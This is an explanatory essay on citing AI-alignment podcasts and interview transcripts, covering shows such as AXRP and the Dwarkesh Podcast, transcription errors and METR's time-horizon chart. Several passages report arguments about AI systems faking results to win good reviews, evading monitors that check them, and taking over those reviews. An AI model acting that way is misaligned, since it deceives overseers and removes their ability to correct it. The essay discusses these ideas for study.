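# Podcasts and Long Interviews as Sources in AI Alignment

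## The interview series and what it means to cite them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend. The field is young and has few textbooks, and the systems it studies change from month to month. Newcomers have to piece together the field's shared assumptions from papers, blog posts, forum threads and recordings of researchers talking. Some of these recordings last an hour, others more than seven. Writers cite these recordings for forecasts, for positions in disputes, and sometimes for facts about what goes on inside AI companies.

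Part of the reason is that much of the field's discussion never appears in papers. According to *Between Hype and History*, an American Affairs review essay on a book of AI interviews, many people at the leading AI companies in San Francisco know one another, and information there travels through conversations, private chats, shared documents, informal blogs and one podcast in particular. This is an essayist's impression of one city, and the essayist admires the podcast. Of these channels, though, only the blogs and the podcast leave a record that an outsider can look up and quote.

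A field's canon is the set of works its members cite as reference points and expect one another to know. Interviews are an awkward fit for a canon because podcast guests answer questions they have just heard, whereas researchers have usually drafted, cut and reconsidered each sentence of a paper.

### Shorthand that guests use

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Speakers set the threshold differently, and many never state theirs. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other level of AI capability, will arrive, so it is worth checking which level the speaker meant. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) defended his expectation of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by 2030. Listing that year among AGI dates would mix forecasts of two different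 levels of capability.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and here the looseness is worse. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to online content creators, the organiser asked Liron Shapira (2026) to define the term. Shapira answered with his own number, about 50%, and added that one could use the whole range from 10% to 90%. The organiser then had to ask whether the time frame was five years. Shapira said it was roughly twenty, though he thought the dangerous point was probably only a few years away. One of the creators gave 80% on the condition that people end up building superintelligence, and a lower number overall, since they might stop. A table listing only 50% and 80% would make the two speakers appear to disagree, when they quite possibly agree.

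### Podcasts for people in or near the field

A research podcast is an interview series for people in or near a field, usually about a guest's own work. AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is the clearest case. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020 to talk with researchers about what is in their papers, why they wrote them, and how the work might lower the risk of an existential catastrophe ("x-risk"). He defines such a catastrophe as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential", which need not involve anyone dying. Filan was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. His first three guests came from the same centre, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021).

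The topics on Filan's episode list have since widened from technical subjects such as adversarial policies and learned optimization to include lawsuits against AI companies, AI-enabled coups and property rights for AIs. Filan now works on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to its staff page, METR's *Daniel Filan*. The conversations are long. He also posts the transcripts on the forum LessWrong, and LessWrong's *AXRP* page lists a reading time of 107 minutes for the episode on AI control.

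AXRP was still running in August 2026, when Filan released episode 50, a interview of two hours and forty minutes with Eli Lifland about the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The podcast directory radio.at lists 63 episodes, more than the numbering suggests, because Filan gives some of them decimal numbers (7.5, 38.4), which citations have to include. His site also links to a game in which players guess which episode a random sentence came from.

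The 80,000 Hours Podcast covered a much broader range of topics when it started. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a social purpose, released the first episode in June 2017, with Robert Wiblin as the main host. The EA Forum's list of past guests includes the philosophers Peter Singer and David Chalmers and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. In a staff post from late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported about 127,000 subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts, and expected around 80% of episodes to concern AI for the foreseeable future. Some listeners disliked the change. One who had recommended the show to dozens of people now recommended it to nobody, another found non-technical talk about AI highly repetitive, and a member of the team replied that they had begun to worry about the same thing.

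That post also contains some evidence that a podcast can influence who works in the field. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had interested them in work on global catastrophic risks. Among those who said that 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. 80,000 Hours reported this figure while explaining why it wants to spend more on its podcast, and the figure concerns careers rather than citations. Still, most claims about the influence of these shows have weaker evidence behind them. The series was active in August 2026, with four hosts. TuneIn's *80,000 Hours Podcast* page has two episodes on AGI timelines from a single week of that month, one by Wiblin and one with Toby Ord of Oxford University.

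The Future of Life Institute Podcast is older than either. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The directory Play Podcasts dates the podcast to 2015 and lists 269 episodes, with a median length of an hour and five minutes. Gus Docker, the current host, interviews researchers, policy experts, philosophers and technologists. In mid-2026, new episodes came out about every two weeks.

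Michaël Trazzi started *The Inside View* for people to discuss their "inside views" about existential risk from AI, meaning predictions built from the details of the problem rather than from the record of similar cases. His guests have included the alignment researchers Neel Nanda and David Krueger, and, on AI governance, Katja Grace and Holly Elmore. The series appears to have stopped. The newest episode listed on Apple Podcasts, with the researcher Owain Evans, dates from August 2024.

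The Cognitive Revolution interviews alignment researchers as well as founders and investors. Erik Torenberg and Nathan Labenz started the podcast in February 2023 to interview "the builders on the edge of AI", in the words of its launch notice. Labenz, who had earlier founded Waymark, a generative AI content company, hopes to keep leaders in business, policy and universities up to date. Pod Engine's *The Cognitive Revolution* page lists Labenz and Prakash Narayanan as hosts of the weekly show, which had reached 405 episodes and 20.5 million YouTube views by mid-2026.

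Shapira started Doom Debates in mid-2024 with a more combative format. He looks for well-informed guests, asks them why their P(doom) is not above 50% like his, and tries to change their minds. Gary Marcus, Max Tegmark, Vitalik Buterin and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt have all taken part. *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira's appeal for donations from mid-to-late 2026, reports more than 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and 10,000 podcast downloads a month. Guests quoted from the show were speaking under pressure, which may have sharpened a vague view or drawn out a number they would never have volunteered.

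### Shows with a broad public

General-audience podcasts treat alignment as one subject among several. Of these, the Dwarkesh Podcast has moved closest to the field. Dwarkesh Patel started it in 2020 as The Lunar Society, while he was a student at the University of Texas at Austin. According to American Affairs, his early guests were mostly academics and authors, starting with economists from George Mason University. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Patel had published interviews with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and AI became his main subject.

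Patel has a computer science degree and has never worked for an AI lab. *Dwarkeshpatel* (2026), from the analytics firm CreatorDB, gives a rough figure of 1.4 million YouTube followers for him in September 2026. That month, in *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) and the AI researcher discussed how anyone would know that models are aligned before letting them improve themselves. The episode in which Patel defended his own 2030 forecast followed on 24 November, and he is now someone others quote as well as an interviewer.

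The Lex Fridman Podcast is larger still. Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, began it in April 2018 by interviewing scientists and academics, often for two or three hours. *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, puts his YouTube following at close to five million subscribers. His guests now include Donald Trump, Narendra Modi, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Fridman says that he is not a journalist, and according to the profile he hardly ever challenges a falsehood, so the fact that he left a guest's claim unchallenged is not evidence that the claim is sound. He still devotes whole episodes to AI, such as episode 490 with Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*.

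Bankless is a cryptocurrency show hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman. It covers AI mostly where it relates to cryptocurrency, as in the episode *AI on Ethereum* (2026), an hour-and-a-half conversation with two developers about AI agents that use wallets and deploy contracts on a blockchain. The show was still releasing its weekly news round-up in early September 2026. People in alignment know it mainly for a February 2023 episode in which Yudkowsky told the hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone.

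These audience figures are hard to compare because 80,000 Hours adds up subscribers on three platforms, CreatorDB counts followers on one, and Shapira counts hours. Only Shapira compares shows on a single measure. By his own estimate, people spend about 25 times as long with the Dwarkesh Podcast as with Doom Debates.

### Three uses of one quotation

Somebody who cites an interview may want to show that a person held a view, or to put forward an argument that the person made, or to establish a fact about the world. The footnote looks the same in all three cases. An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that Ruiz, an engineer at an AI company, says on a podcast in March 2025: "I've stopped believing that monitoring will save us. Our monitor missed four in ten of the sabotage attempts we planted, and a model that really wanted to hide would do better than our plants did."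 (A monitor here is a second AI system that checks the work of the first.)

A writer can cite this recording to show that Ruiz had lost faith in monitoring by March 2025. It is about as good as evidence gets for that claim, whether or not she was right about monitoring. It can still mislead, because Ruiz may have exaggerated for effect or changed her mind in April. The writer should therefore include the date and not write "Ruiz thinks" a year later.

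Another writer may care only about Ruiz's argument, which is roughly that engineers planted the sabotage, a model with its own reasons to hide would hide better, and so the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. This argument would be just as strong if a stranger had made it on a forum, and it wouldn't weaken if Ruiz later changed her mind. A reader could object that the engineers were perhaps cleverer than the model and planted attempts that were harder to catch than anything it would come up with alone, in which case the measured rate is too high.

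The third use is to cite Ruiz for the claim that the monitor missed 40% of the attempts. This treats her as a witness, so the writer needs to know whether she ran the tests or only heard about them, how many attempts there were, and whether "four in ten" is an exact result or a rounded memory of one. If the company published a report, the writer should cite the report. The usual mistake is to shift from one use to another, so that "Ruiz said her company's monitor missed four in ten" becomes "monitors miss 40% of sabotage attempts" two papers later, with the podcast cited as proof.

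The uses overlap a little. If Ruiz has spent years building monitors and has seen results that nobody has published, her loss of faith is itself some reason to doubt monitoring, though how strong a reason depends on her access and track record. This matters most for forecasts, because nobody can yet check a P(doom) or a timeline against what happened, and a listener who gives such a number any weight is relying on the speaker's judgement.

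An example of this difference came up in the same session where Shapira gave his 50%. One of the creators said he lacked the technical expertise to form his own P(doom) and deferred to experts. He cited a paper he had seen a while ago which, as he remembered it, surveyed thousands of AI researchers and found an average risk of 10% to 20% of extinction or mass dystopia. The transcript is good evidence of what he believed and where he got it, but the source for what the researchers answered is the survey itself.

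## What researchers say in interviews that they have not written

Sometimes a researcher stops believing an argument, or remembers how a well-known chart came about, and the only public record is an interview of an hour or two. It takes some checking to tell how much the interview adds to the written literature, because speakers have often written down more than their listeners realise.

### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

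In July 2020, 80,000 Hours released a 158-minute interview with Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The longest part is about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for years the standard book-length case for worrying about AI takeover. The classic argument is roughly that an AI system could quickly go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability, and that if its goals differed from ours even slightly, nobody would have a chance to correct them. Garfinkel no longer found this very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety and AI governance as high priorities.

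In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), much of Garfinkel's doubt concerned the speed of AI development. He discussed the "brain in a box" picture, in which one system leaps ahead while the rest of the world still has little AI. If narrow systems slowly become more general instead, he argued, people will be less likely to be caught unprepared. He also thought that nobody living long before the agricultural or industrial revolution could have done much to steer it, which is a reason to doubt that we can steer an AI revolution now.

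Garfinkel then invited questions on the EA Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and a reader of the transcript challenged both points. The reader wrote that the comparison with agriculture works only to the extent that AI arrives slowly, since anyone who shaped an AGI more powerful than the rest of the world would have shaped the future. The reader added that even a fairly slow arrival might end with one system in charge, because the first system clearly more general than a human might not need a very big jump to reach that position.

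The 80,000 Hours interview with Garfinkel, published in July 2020, gave the fullest public version of his criticism, and probably the one with the largest audience, but the criticism is at least a year older. Garfinkel (2018) had already argued for "measured skepticism" in a London talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, and 80,000 Hours recorded the interview about a year before publishing it. The show notes also linked to two slide decks and a draft essay on fast takeoff.

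Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected to a line on one of Garfinkel's slides, which he read as implying that nobody had noticed the problems with the classic arguments until recently. He linked to four of his own posts and comments that had raised some of them, though he was glad that Garfinkel had made the criticism more systematic and prominent. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to imply this, and that on the podcast he had named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace as people who wrote good critiques more than a decade earlier. He believed he had mentioned Dai too. The podcast gave earlier critics more credit than the slide did, probably because slides have little room for it.

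The thread then turned to how the community's views had changed, a question no paper had taken up. Garfinkel remembered a time a few years earlier when people wondered whether a machine learning PhD still made sense, since AGI might arrive before graduation. Another participant remembered no such talk, only a joke to the opposite effect by Demis Hassabis at a 2016 event, and attributed the change in views to newcomers with machine learning backgrounds. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that these newcomers had started in other fields, in his own case programming languages, and the participant corrected the comment. These conflicting memories don't settle what people believed in 2017, but the interview prompted several witnesses to write them down.

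### Why AI might turn out safe anyway

A paper usually defends one claim, but people asked why they are less worried than their colleagues tend to give many smaller reasons, several of which they would never bother to write up. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, recorded such conversations with Shah, Hanson, Adam Gleave and Paul Christiano, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI.

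In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano described several "saving throws", a role-playing term for dice rolls that let a character escape harm. He said there may be no real problem, or people may cope with it simply by trying. If it is too hard for that, researchers may still understand it well enough on paper to solve it in advance, and if they don't, people may decline to build the dangerous system. He added that even unaligned AI is probably not that bad, a view he called somewhat distinctive but said contributed little to his argument.

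Suppose, for illustration, that there are four ways out and each has a one-in-two chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen, but it rises to one in two if a single cause, such as general carelessness, decides them all. Christiano raised this problem himself, saying that an incompetent society is more likely to fail both at the technical work and at holding back. But he also thought that partial successes could add up, so that a bit of theory, a bit of luck and a bit of restraint could together achieve what none of them would alone.

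Rohin Shah later summarised all four conversations in his Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that Christiano gives each saving throw a decent probability and that any one of them "suffices to avoid doom". This is a fair summary of the main idea, but it omits the shared cause and the partial successes, which makes Christiano's argument seem tidier than it was.

The summary did help with another of his arguments. Christiano had said that few things can each cut the value of the future by 10%, because otherwise there would be nothing left. A hundred such things would leave $0.9^{100}$, or about one part in 38,000. (In the interview, he guessed a thousandth, then something smaller.) He concluded that, before looking at any details, one should doubt that AI is one of these things. Readers of Shah's summary found this odd, and one imagined three risks that could each ruin the future alone. The expected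 value is then already close to zero, and only fixing all three risks would restore it. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since Christiano's argument assumes that the future is currently worth a lot, which is part of what pessimists deny.

Without relying on that assumption, Christiano also answered the pessimists' common argument that good goals are a tiny target in the space of possible goals. He said that programs that do your taxes are also a tiny target in the space of possible programs, which people hit because they select for it. The question is then how well people can select for good goals, and Christiano thought there were real difficulties there. For instance, an AI might behave well only until it was safe for it to stop.

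The other guests had different reasons for optimism. Hanson expects AI to progress in small steps, because he thinks intelligence is a large collection of not very general tools. Gleave doubted that a system starting with no resources and no legal protection could fight all of humanity. Shah found that all four were unconvinced by the traditional arguments, expected the problem to become easier to solve as people learn more about AI, and expected machine learning researchers to try to solve it once the evidence came in. This agreement is weak evidence of what the field thinks, because all four were relatively optimistic to begin with.

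Shah also summarised his own interview, about five months after giving it. He still broadly agreed with what he had said but thought he had emphasised the wrong things. Much of the interview was about technical points, such as whether future systems will have anything like a separate, explicit goal, but these mattered to him mainly as examples. He wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers won't ignore, and from thinking that the arguments for risk are not watertight. Someone working from the transcript alone could have listed all his reasons correctly and still misjudged which ones he was relying on. This tends to happen because guests talk longest about whatever the interviewer asks about.

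Near the beginning of the conversation with Christiano, Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, said she had just read his interview with 80,000 Hours, which she thought covered much of the same reasoning. "They probably did," he said. "I don't remember exactly what's in there, but it was a lot of words." He then worked out his position again from scratch. Later he warned that his numbers (about 10% for the share of the future's value lost through misalignment) were very made up, that he would give different ones if asked again, and that his views varied more from day to day than they changed over time. A disagreement between two of his interviews is therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind in between.

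In the 80,000 Hours transcript of that earlier interview, he also said that competitive pressure, "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". Later in the same answer, he said that without any competition there would still be a problem, perhaps a third as large. Most writers would have corrected the first statement, but the transcript keeps both, and a hurried reader could quote either one.

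### An exchange with Christiano

Shah named a likely crux between himself and more pessimistic researchers. He expected the machine learning community to solve problems as they appeared, rather than apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He did not know why people's intuitions about this differed. AXRP episode 12, again with Christiano as the guest, comes closer to an answer because the interviewer kept asking.

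Filan began with an objection that he said many people feel, which is that moderately naughty AI systems will appear before catastrophic ones, and people will fix the moderately naughty ones. He asked why that isn't enough.

Christiano asked Filan to picture an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. This employee does plenty of useful work but sometimes fakes the numbers. The manager, who reviews the work every week, finds out a week later and changes the rule so that anything that looks bad within the following month also counts against the employee, who then stops faking. AI developers could do the same by training their systems against a longer review period, and it would work, but the systems would still care only about the review.

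Filan then questioned the premise that people would apply a fix that predictably leaves the way open to disaster, asking, "Why would people do something so transparently silly?" Until then, Christiano had been describing how AI systems behave. The question showed that his argument also needed a claim about people, that they will either fail to recognize that the fix is inadequate or recognize it and carry on.

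He replied that it may not look silly to the people doing it. A longer review period has fixed every problem they have seen so far, and the remaining danger is always of a kind they have not seen, on a longer time scale or with a more elaborate deception. He worried about a case in which people can check on their AI systems only through other AI systems, which also want good reviews. Those systems might then fool everyone irreversibly, for example by taking over the reviews. He granted that people would be "predictably leaving themselves open to this risk", but he thought it would be hard to show that the disaster was due in any given year. Many people would be vaguely worried, but without a specific thing to ask for, they would be told that if we stop, someone else will do it worse.

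A sceptic could still say that this underrates people, who do sometimes hold back from something profitable because of a danger they have never seen happen. Christiano said he hoped people could be persuaded, but was unsure whether they could, or for how long. But he and Shah now disagree about something much more specific than intuition: whether the early failures will look enough like the catastrophe for researchers to draw the right lesson from them.

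Christiano's answer was supposed to have two parts, and he gave the second after Filan asked, "Was there a part two?" He said the underlying problem may be hard to fix even for people who want to fix it, because they may not be able to tell which of their methods are band-aids and which go deeper. He added that he knew of no long-term plan for building ever more capable systems that stay aligned. This is arguably the more important half of the answer, and he might never have given it if Filan hadn't reminded him.

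A good reviewer can ask the same questions about a paper that an interviewer asks, but the author then revises the text, so readers never see the gap in the original argument. Readers of an interview transcript can see where the gap was and what the author said to fill it.

### Rein on what time horizons leave out

For a measurement, the most useful thing an author can offer in conversation is often a list of what it does not show. The evaluation group METR publishes a widely discussed chart of AI models' "time horizons". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

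$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon ($t = h$). Since 2019 the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

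David Rein, who co-wrote "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", discussed the paper in AXRP episode 47 (Filan, January 2026). Several of his caveats were already in the paper, where Kwa and colleagues reported that models do worse on "messier" tasks and that real work rarely comes with automatic scoring. A writer can cite the paper for those points.

The interview is more useful on why the authors measured difficulty by time. Filan objected that a simple differential equation may take no longer than a two-digit multiplication for people who know how to do each, yet the equation is surely harder. Rein answered that the authors wanted to leave expertise out. He said models could already do Olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, but failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He suggested that, with expertise set aside, human time might track something closer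 to agency, or to the number of actions a task requires, but he called this speculative and said he did not want to over-claim.

He also said that one colleague at METR disagreed with calling any of the tasks messy, because they all come with a scoring rule and instructions, whereas in real work much of the difficulty is finding out "what the hell you should do in the first place". If the colleague is right, the paper compares only tasks at the clean end of the range, and its finding that models improved at a similar rate on cleaner and messier tasks is less reassuring than it looks.

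Kwa and colleagues lead with the seven-month doubling since 2019 and add that progress may have sped up in 2024, but Rein recalled that the team found the faster trend first. As he remembered it, Ben West made the first version of the chart in December 2024 using only that year's models, and it showed a doubling every four months. The team then added older models to see whether the trend extended backwards, and got the slower figure. So they did not first notice the faster trend when a new model landed above the line. Rein called fitting two separate trends to ten or fifteen points "pretty sketchy", and said he had very low confidence in his guess that progress was now on the four-month trend.

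The guess held up. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Horizons on the new estimates were growing about tenfold a year, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, which works out to a doubling every 3.6 months.

The figures Rein gave from memory are less reliable. Asked when models became able to do tasks of three to fifteen minutes, he first said around 2022. He then counted back from the current two hours in seven-month steps, reached fifteen minutes in the middle of 2023, and concluded that the model must have been roughly GPT-4. Three seven-month steps back from September 2025 lead to December 2023. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, reports that METR's method puts GPT-4's horizon at four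 minutes. That is within the range Filan asked about, but anyone who took fifteen minutes from the transcript as GPT-4's score would overstate it by almost a factor of four.

The recording date also matters. Rein put the best time horizon at about two hours, while the episode's description gives nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures were correct at the time, but the episode came out more than three months after it was recorded. Filan anticipated the confusion and stopped the conversation to establish that "currently" meant late September 2025.

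Less than three weeks after the episode, METR (2026) published a note by one of the paper's main authors on how people misread the chart, which weakens the case for citing the interview. The author wrote that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself, because models usually finish much faster than people do. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software. Rein had also mentioned these computer tasks, but gave only a rough figure of "a couple minutes or something".

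The note is about as frank as the interview. Its author admitted that the team did "the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result", because building tasks and timing people was so expensive, and that the 80% version of the measure was "kind of an afterthought". An informal note can thus offer the candour for which people often prefer interviews to papers, and its writer can look up the numbers. METR has also kept its written caveats up to date. Since May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning, absent from any 2025 recording, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The transcript is more useful for the order in which the team found its two trends and for its mention of the colleague who thought none of the tasks were messy.

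### Where ideas come from

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks that papers leave out stories like the one about West's first chart all the time. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, an August 2024 conversation that he and Patel later rearranged and trimmed, he criticized the research literature for "a systematic falsification of the actual origins of ideas". He said that papers present discoveries as the result of insight when they often came from trial and error with a lot of computing power. Researchers who succeeded by luck then read other people's papers, conclude that other labs work by deep thought, and dismiss their own experience as unrepresentative. Branwen thought this was one reason so many people failed to see that larger models trained with more computing power would keep getting better.

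This is a strong claim, and Branwen, who reads the literature closely but doesn't work in a lab, supported it with examples but no count. West's chart is a mild case. The paper puts its broadest result first, as papers usually do, and leaves out the order of discovery, but nobody falsified anything.

Memory, like papers, makes the past look tidier than it was. Rein added "if my memory is right" to his story about the chart. When Patel suggested that wide reading across many fields had helped Branwen see early where AI was going, Branwen declined the credit, saying he had not used primatology to reach his view of AI and was making that connection after the fact. Most guests would probably have accepted the credit. An interview about how an idea arose is best treated as a lead to follow up in drafts, emails or dated posts, if any survive.

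Branwen agreed to the interview to get his small part of the story on the record. He told Patel that future historians will be able to work out a person's lasting traits from their writing, but not how the person felt at a particular time or what they thought of some film, unless it was written down.

### Should a view worth citing be written down?

Soren, who answered Garfinkel in two presentations to the AISafety.com Reading Group, thinks interviews are a poor format for criticism. He wrote that speakers find it hard to qualify every claim carefully, and that at several points he was not sure he had understood Garfinkel. Interviews also lack references, although anyone criticising "the classic arguments" needs to identify the passage they mean, and they cover so much that answering them properly is a huge task. Soren held that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear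 in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about sudden AI takeoff. In an article, Garfinkel would have had to quote those arguments, and readers could have checked them against the sources.

Howie Lempel, who had interviewed Garfinkel, agreed that podcasts have major disadvantages but thought they also have several advantages. He pointed to four documents in the show notes that set out some of the arguments. Soren had seen them, dismissed them early on, and now thought that might have been a mistake. But Lempel also expected most listeners to absorb what they hear on the show and read nothing further. If so, the written version mostly helps the few people who would have checked anyway.

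Soren replied with 80 minutes of video. Lempel said he would probably not find the time to watch it, then noticed that YouTube could show him a transcript.

The best answer to Soren is that without an interview, there would often be no record at all. Lempel knew that Garfinkel had been writing up more of his argument, but not whether he was still working on it. Christiano described his saving throws when asked why his number was lower than other people's. He said he had no particularly crisp answer, and papers rarely start from an answer that tentative. Unrecorded views still circulate. A participant in Garfinkel's forum thread remembered people around 2016 engaged in a "long exegesis of brief, cryptic remarks" that had reached them third-hand. For a while there was excitement because "people at OpenAI" had short timelines, but nobody could say which people, or how short. A transcript at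 least gives readers a name, a date and specific wording to argue with.

That answer doesn't cover researchers who write easily and often. It is reasonable to ask them for a page or two on a view they have held for years. Shah's newsletter shows how little work this can take. Five months after interviewers drew out his reasons, he wrote a few paragraphs that included a correction to his own emphasis. Garfinkel also eventually put more of his side in writing, in a review of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The review was on the reading list for the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. Unlike his 2020 interview, the review responds to a specific text that readers can check.

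## How a recording becomes a transcript or a book

While preparing for his own interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Branwen gathered that hardly anyone both watches an episode and reads its transcript. Most texts differ from their recordings somewhere, and if he is roughly right, few readers ever notice where.

Speech recognition software usually produces the first draft of a transcript. Someone then corrects the words, cuts or rewords passages, perhaps lets the guest review the text, and adds links and headings before publishing. Further corrections may follow weeks later. A verbatim transcript keeps the speaker's words as spoken, including false starts, while an edited transcript has been cut, reordered or reworded. Many published transcripts fall between the two and aren't labeled.

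### What the software gets wrong

Automatic transcripts often get names wrong. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025) compares the closing credits of the radio show On the Media with YouTube's automatic transcript. Of the nine names it discusses, the software got two right. Brooke Gladstone became "Broo Gladstone", and Micah Loewinger became "Michael Owinger". The post attributes such spellings to the fact that current systems build words from short strings of letters and can therefore produce something that isn't a real word. "Michael Owinger" is arguably the worse error, because it looks like a real name and readers are unlikely to check it. One reader suggested giving the software the names from the episode's description, where a person can also check them.

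Similar errors survive in transcripts that people have edited. In *AMA*, an episode he recorded for the launch of his book, Patel describes the book to two Anthropic researchers. According to the transcript on his site, "Goren" explains in the book why general intelligence evolved. This is almost certainly Gwern Branwen, who discusses exactly that in his interview. Later in the transcript, Patel explains the popularity of one guest, the scholar Sarah Payne, by saying he has "electric chairs with her", where he presumably said "lecture series". A bracketed note correcting the name of a scientist Patel had half remembered shows that someone edited this transcript. Gwern's name is spelled correctly elsewhere in it, so a search for "Gwern" will find that passage but miss the one about the book.

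Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the correct text. The formula counts every word equally, so it is a poor guide to whether a quotation is safe to use. In the first transcript of Yudkowsky's February 2023 Bankless episode, he said that Robin Hanson saw their old debate differently, and then "I would probably be happy to expound on that at length." He actually said "and would", meaning that Hanson would be happy to expound. One wrong word in nineteen is an error rate of only about 5%. In another passage, Yudkowsky said "you know" twice before remarking that "any fool can build a crypto system that they think will work". Dropping both removes four words out of sixteen, an error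 rate of 25%, without changing the meaning.

Added words can do more harm than missing ones. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, made up whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the clips they tested. They ran the tests in 2023, on recordings of people with and without a language disorder, so the figure is not an estimate for a podcast made in 2026. But a fluent sentence that nobody spoke is still the hardest kind of error to catch by reading, because no odd spelling gives it away.

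### Eight hours of corrections

Soon after his Bankless episode, Yudkowsky returned to answer listeners' questions live on Twitter. A LessWrong user called vonk posted what seemed to be the only transcript of the session, *Transcript* (2023), after spending more than eight hours correcting misheard words in an automatic one. The work was difficult because Yudkowsky sometimes spoke fast, the audio had gaps, and vonk was not a native English speaker and was new to some of the concepts.

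Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that people could now discuss the session, but he called the text "extremely error-laden" and was not sure it had much value unless people read it with extreme care. In March 2023 he published corrected transcripts of both the Q&A and the main episode, and vonk updated the original post to match.

Many of the corrections are trivial, such as adding a missing "the" to "over the last billion years". Others add information without changing the argument. Yudkowsky named a researcher whose work he considered good, but vonk's text had question marks in place of the name. A reader inferred that it must be Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, but didn't know whether the name was audible. The revised text includes it. Without this correction, someone collecting Yudkowsky's opinions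 of other researchers would have missed this one.

Shortly afterwards, he said that it is harder to decide whether to publish research like Olah's than work on "pure capabilities", meaning work that only makes AI more powerful. Vonk's text had "pure escape" instead. This error does change the meaning, and it is easy to overlook because people worried about AI takeover often talk about AI systems escaping.

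Sometimes two careful listeners hear different things. A reader who sent in about two dozen corrections heard "this present feels full of human ingenuity", but the revised text has "this present field full of human ingenuity", which fits the sentence better. In a few places, nobody could make out the words. In the revised text, Yudkowsky says that AI companies could spend "[10?] times as much money" on alignment without getting to 10% of what they need to do. The question mark shows that the first ten is uncertain, so a careful reader will check the recording before quoting it.

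Andrea Miotti and a user called remember had posted the main episode as *Full Transcript* (2023), which had similar faults. When a host asked why the AI would automatically hate us, Yudkowsky interrupted to say that it doesn't. The first version attributed his interruption to the host, who seemed to be answering his own question. In another passage, Yudkowsky wondered where he might work next. In the first version, he mentions Conjecture, Anthropic and "smaller concerns like Redwood Research", followed by "being the only ones I really trust", which a reader could easily apply to all three organisations. In the corrected version, he repeats Redwood's name before that phrase, so it applies only to Redwood.

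Bensinger's most debatable change was to print "crypto" as "crypto[graphy]" in a remark about people who are good at breaking things. A reader had taken Yudkowsky to mean cryptocurrency, the subject of Bankless, and still thought so after listening again. The reply cited Yudkowsky's tone of voice, the phrase "cryptographical systems" a few sentences later, and an older article in which he compares alignment with cryptography. The reader found this reasonable but thought it was a lot of interpretation for error correction. Bensinger was probably right about the meaning, and because the addition is in brackets, anyone who disagrees can remove it.

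Miotti and "remember" overlooked his corrections at first and added them later, so their page has held at least two different texts. They describe the current one as "lightly edited with ads removed", which would not help a reader tell them apart. Anyone quoting from a page like this should keep a copy or at least note the date.

### How three shows edit

According to Filan, Kate Brunotts has edited the podcast AXRP since October 2024, and Amber Dawn Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022. He doesn't say what they cut or whether guests may revise their answers.

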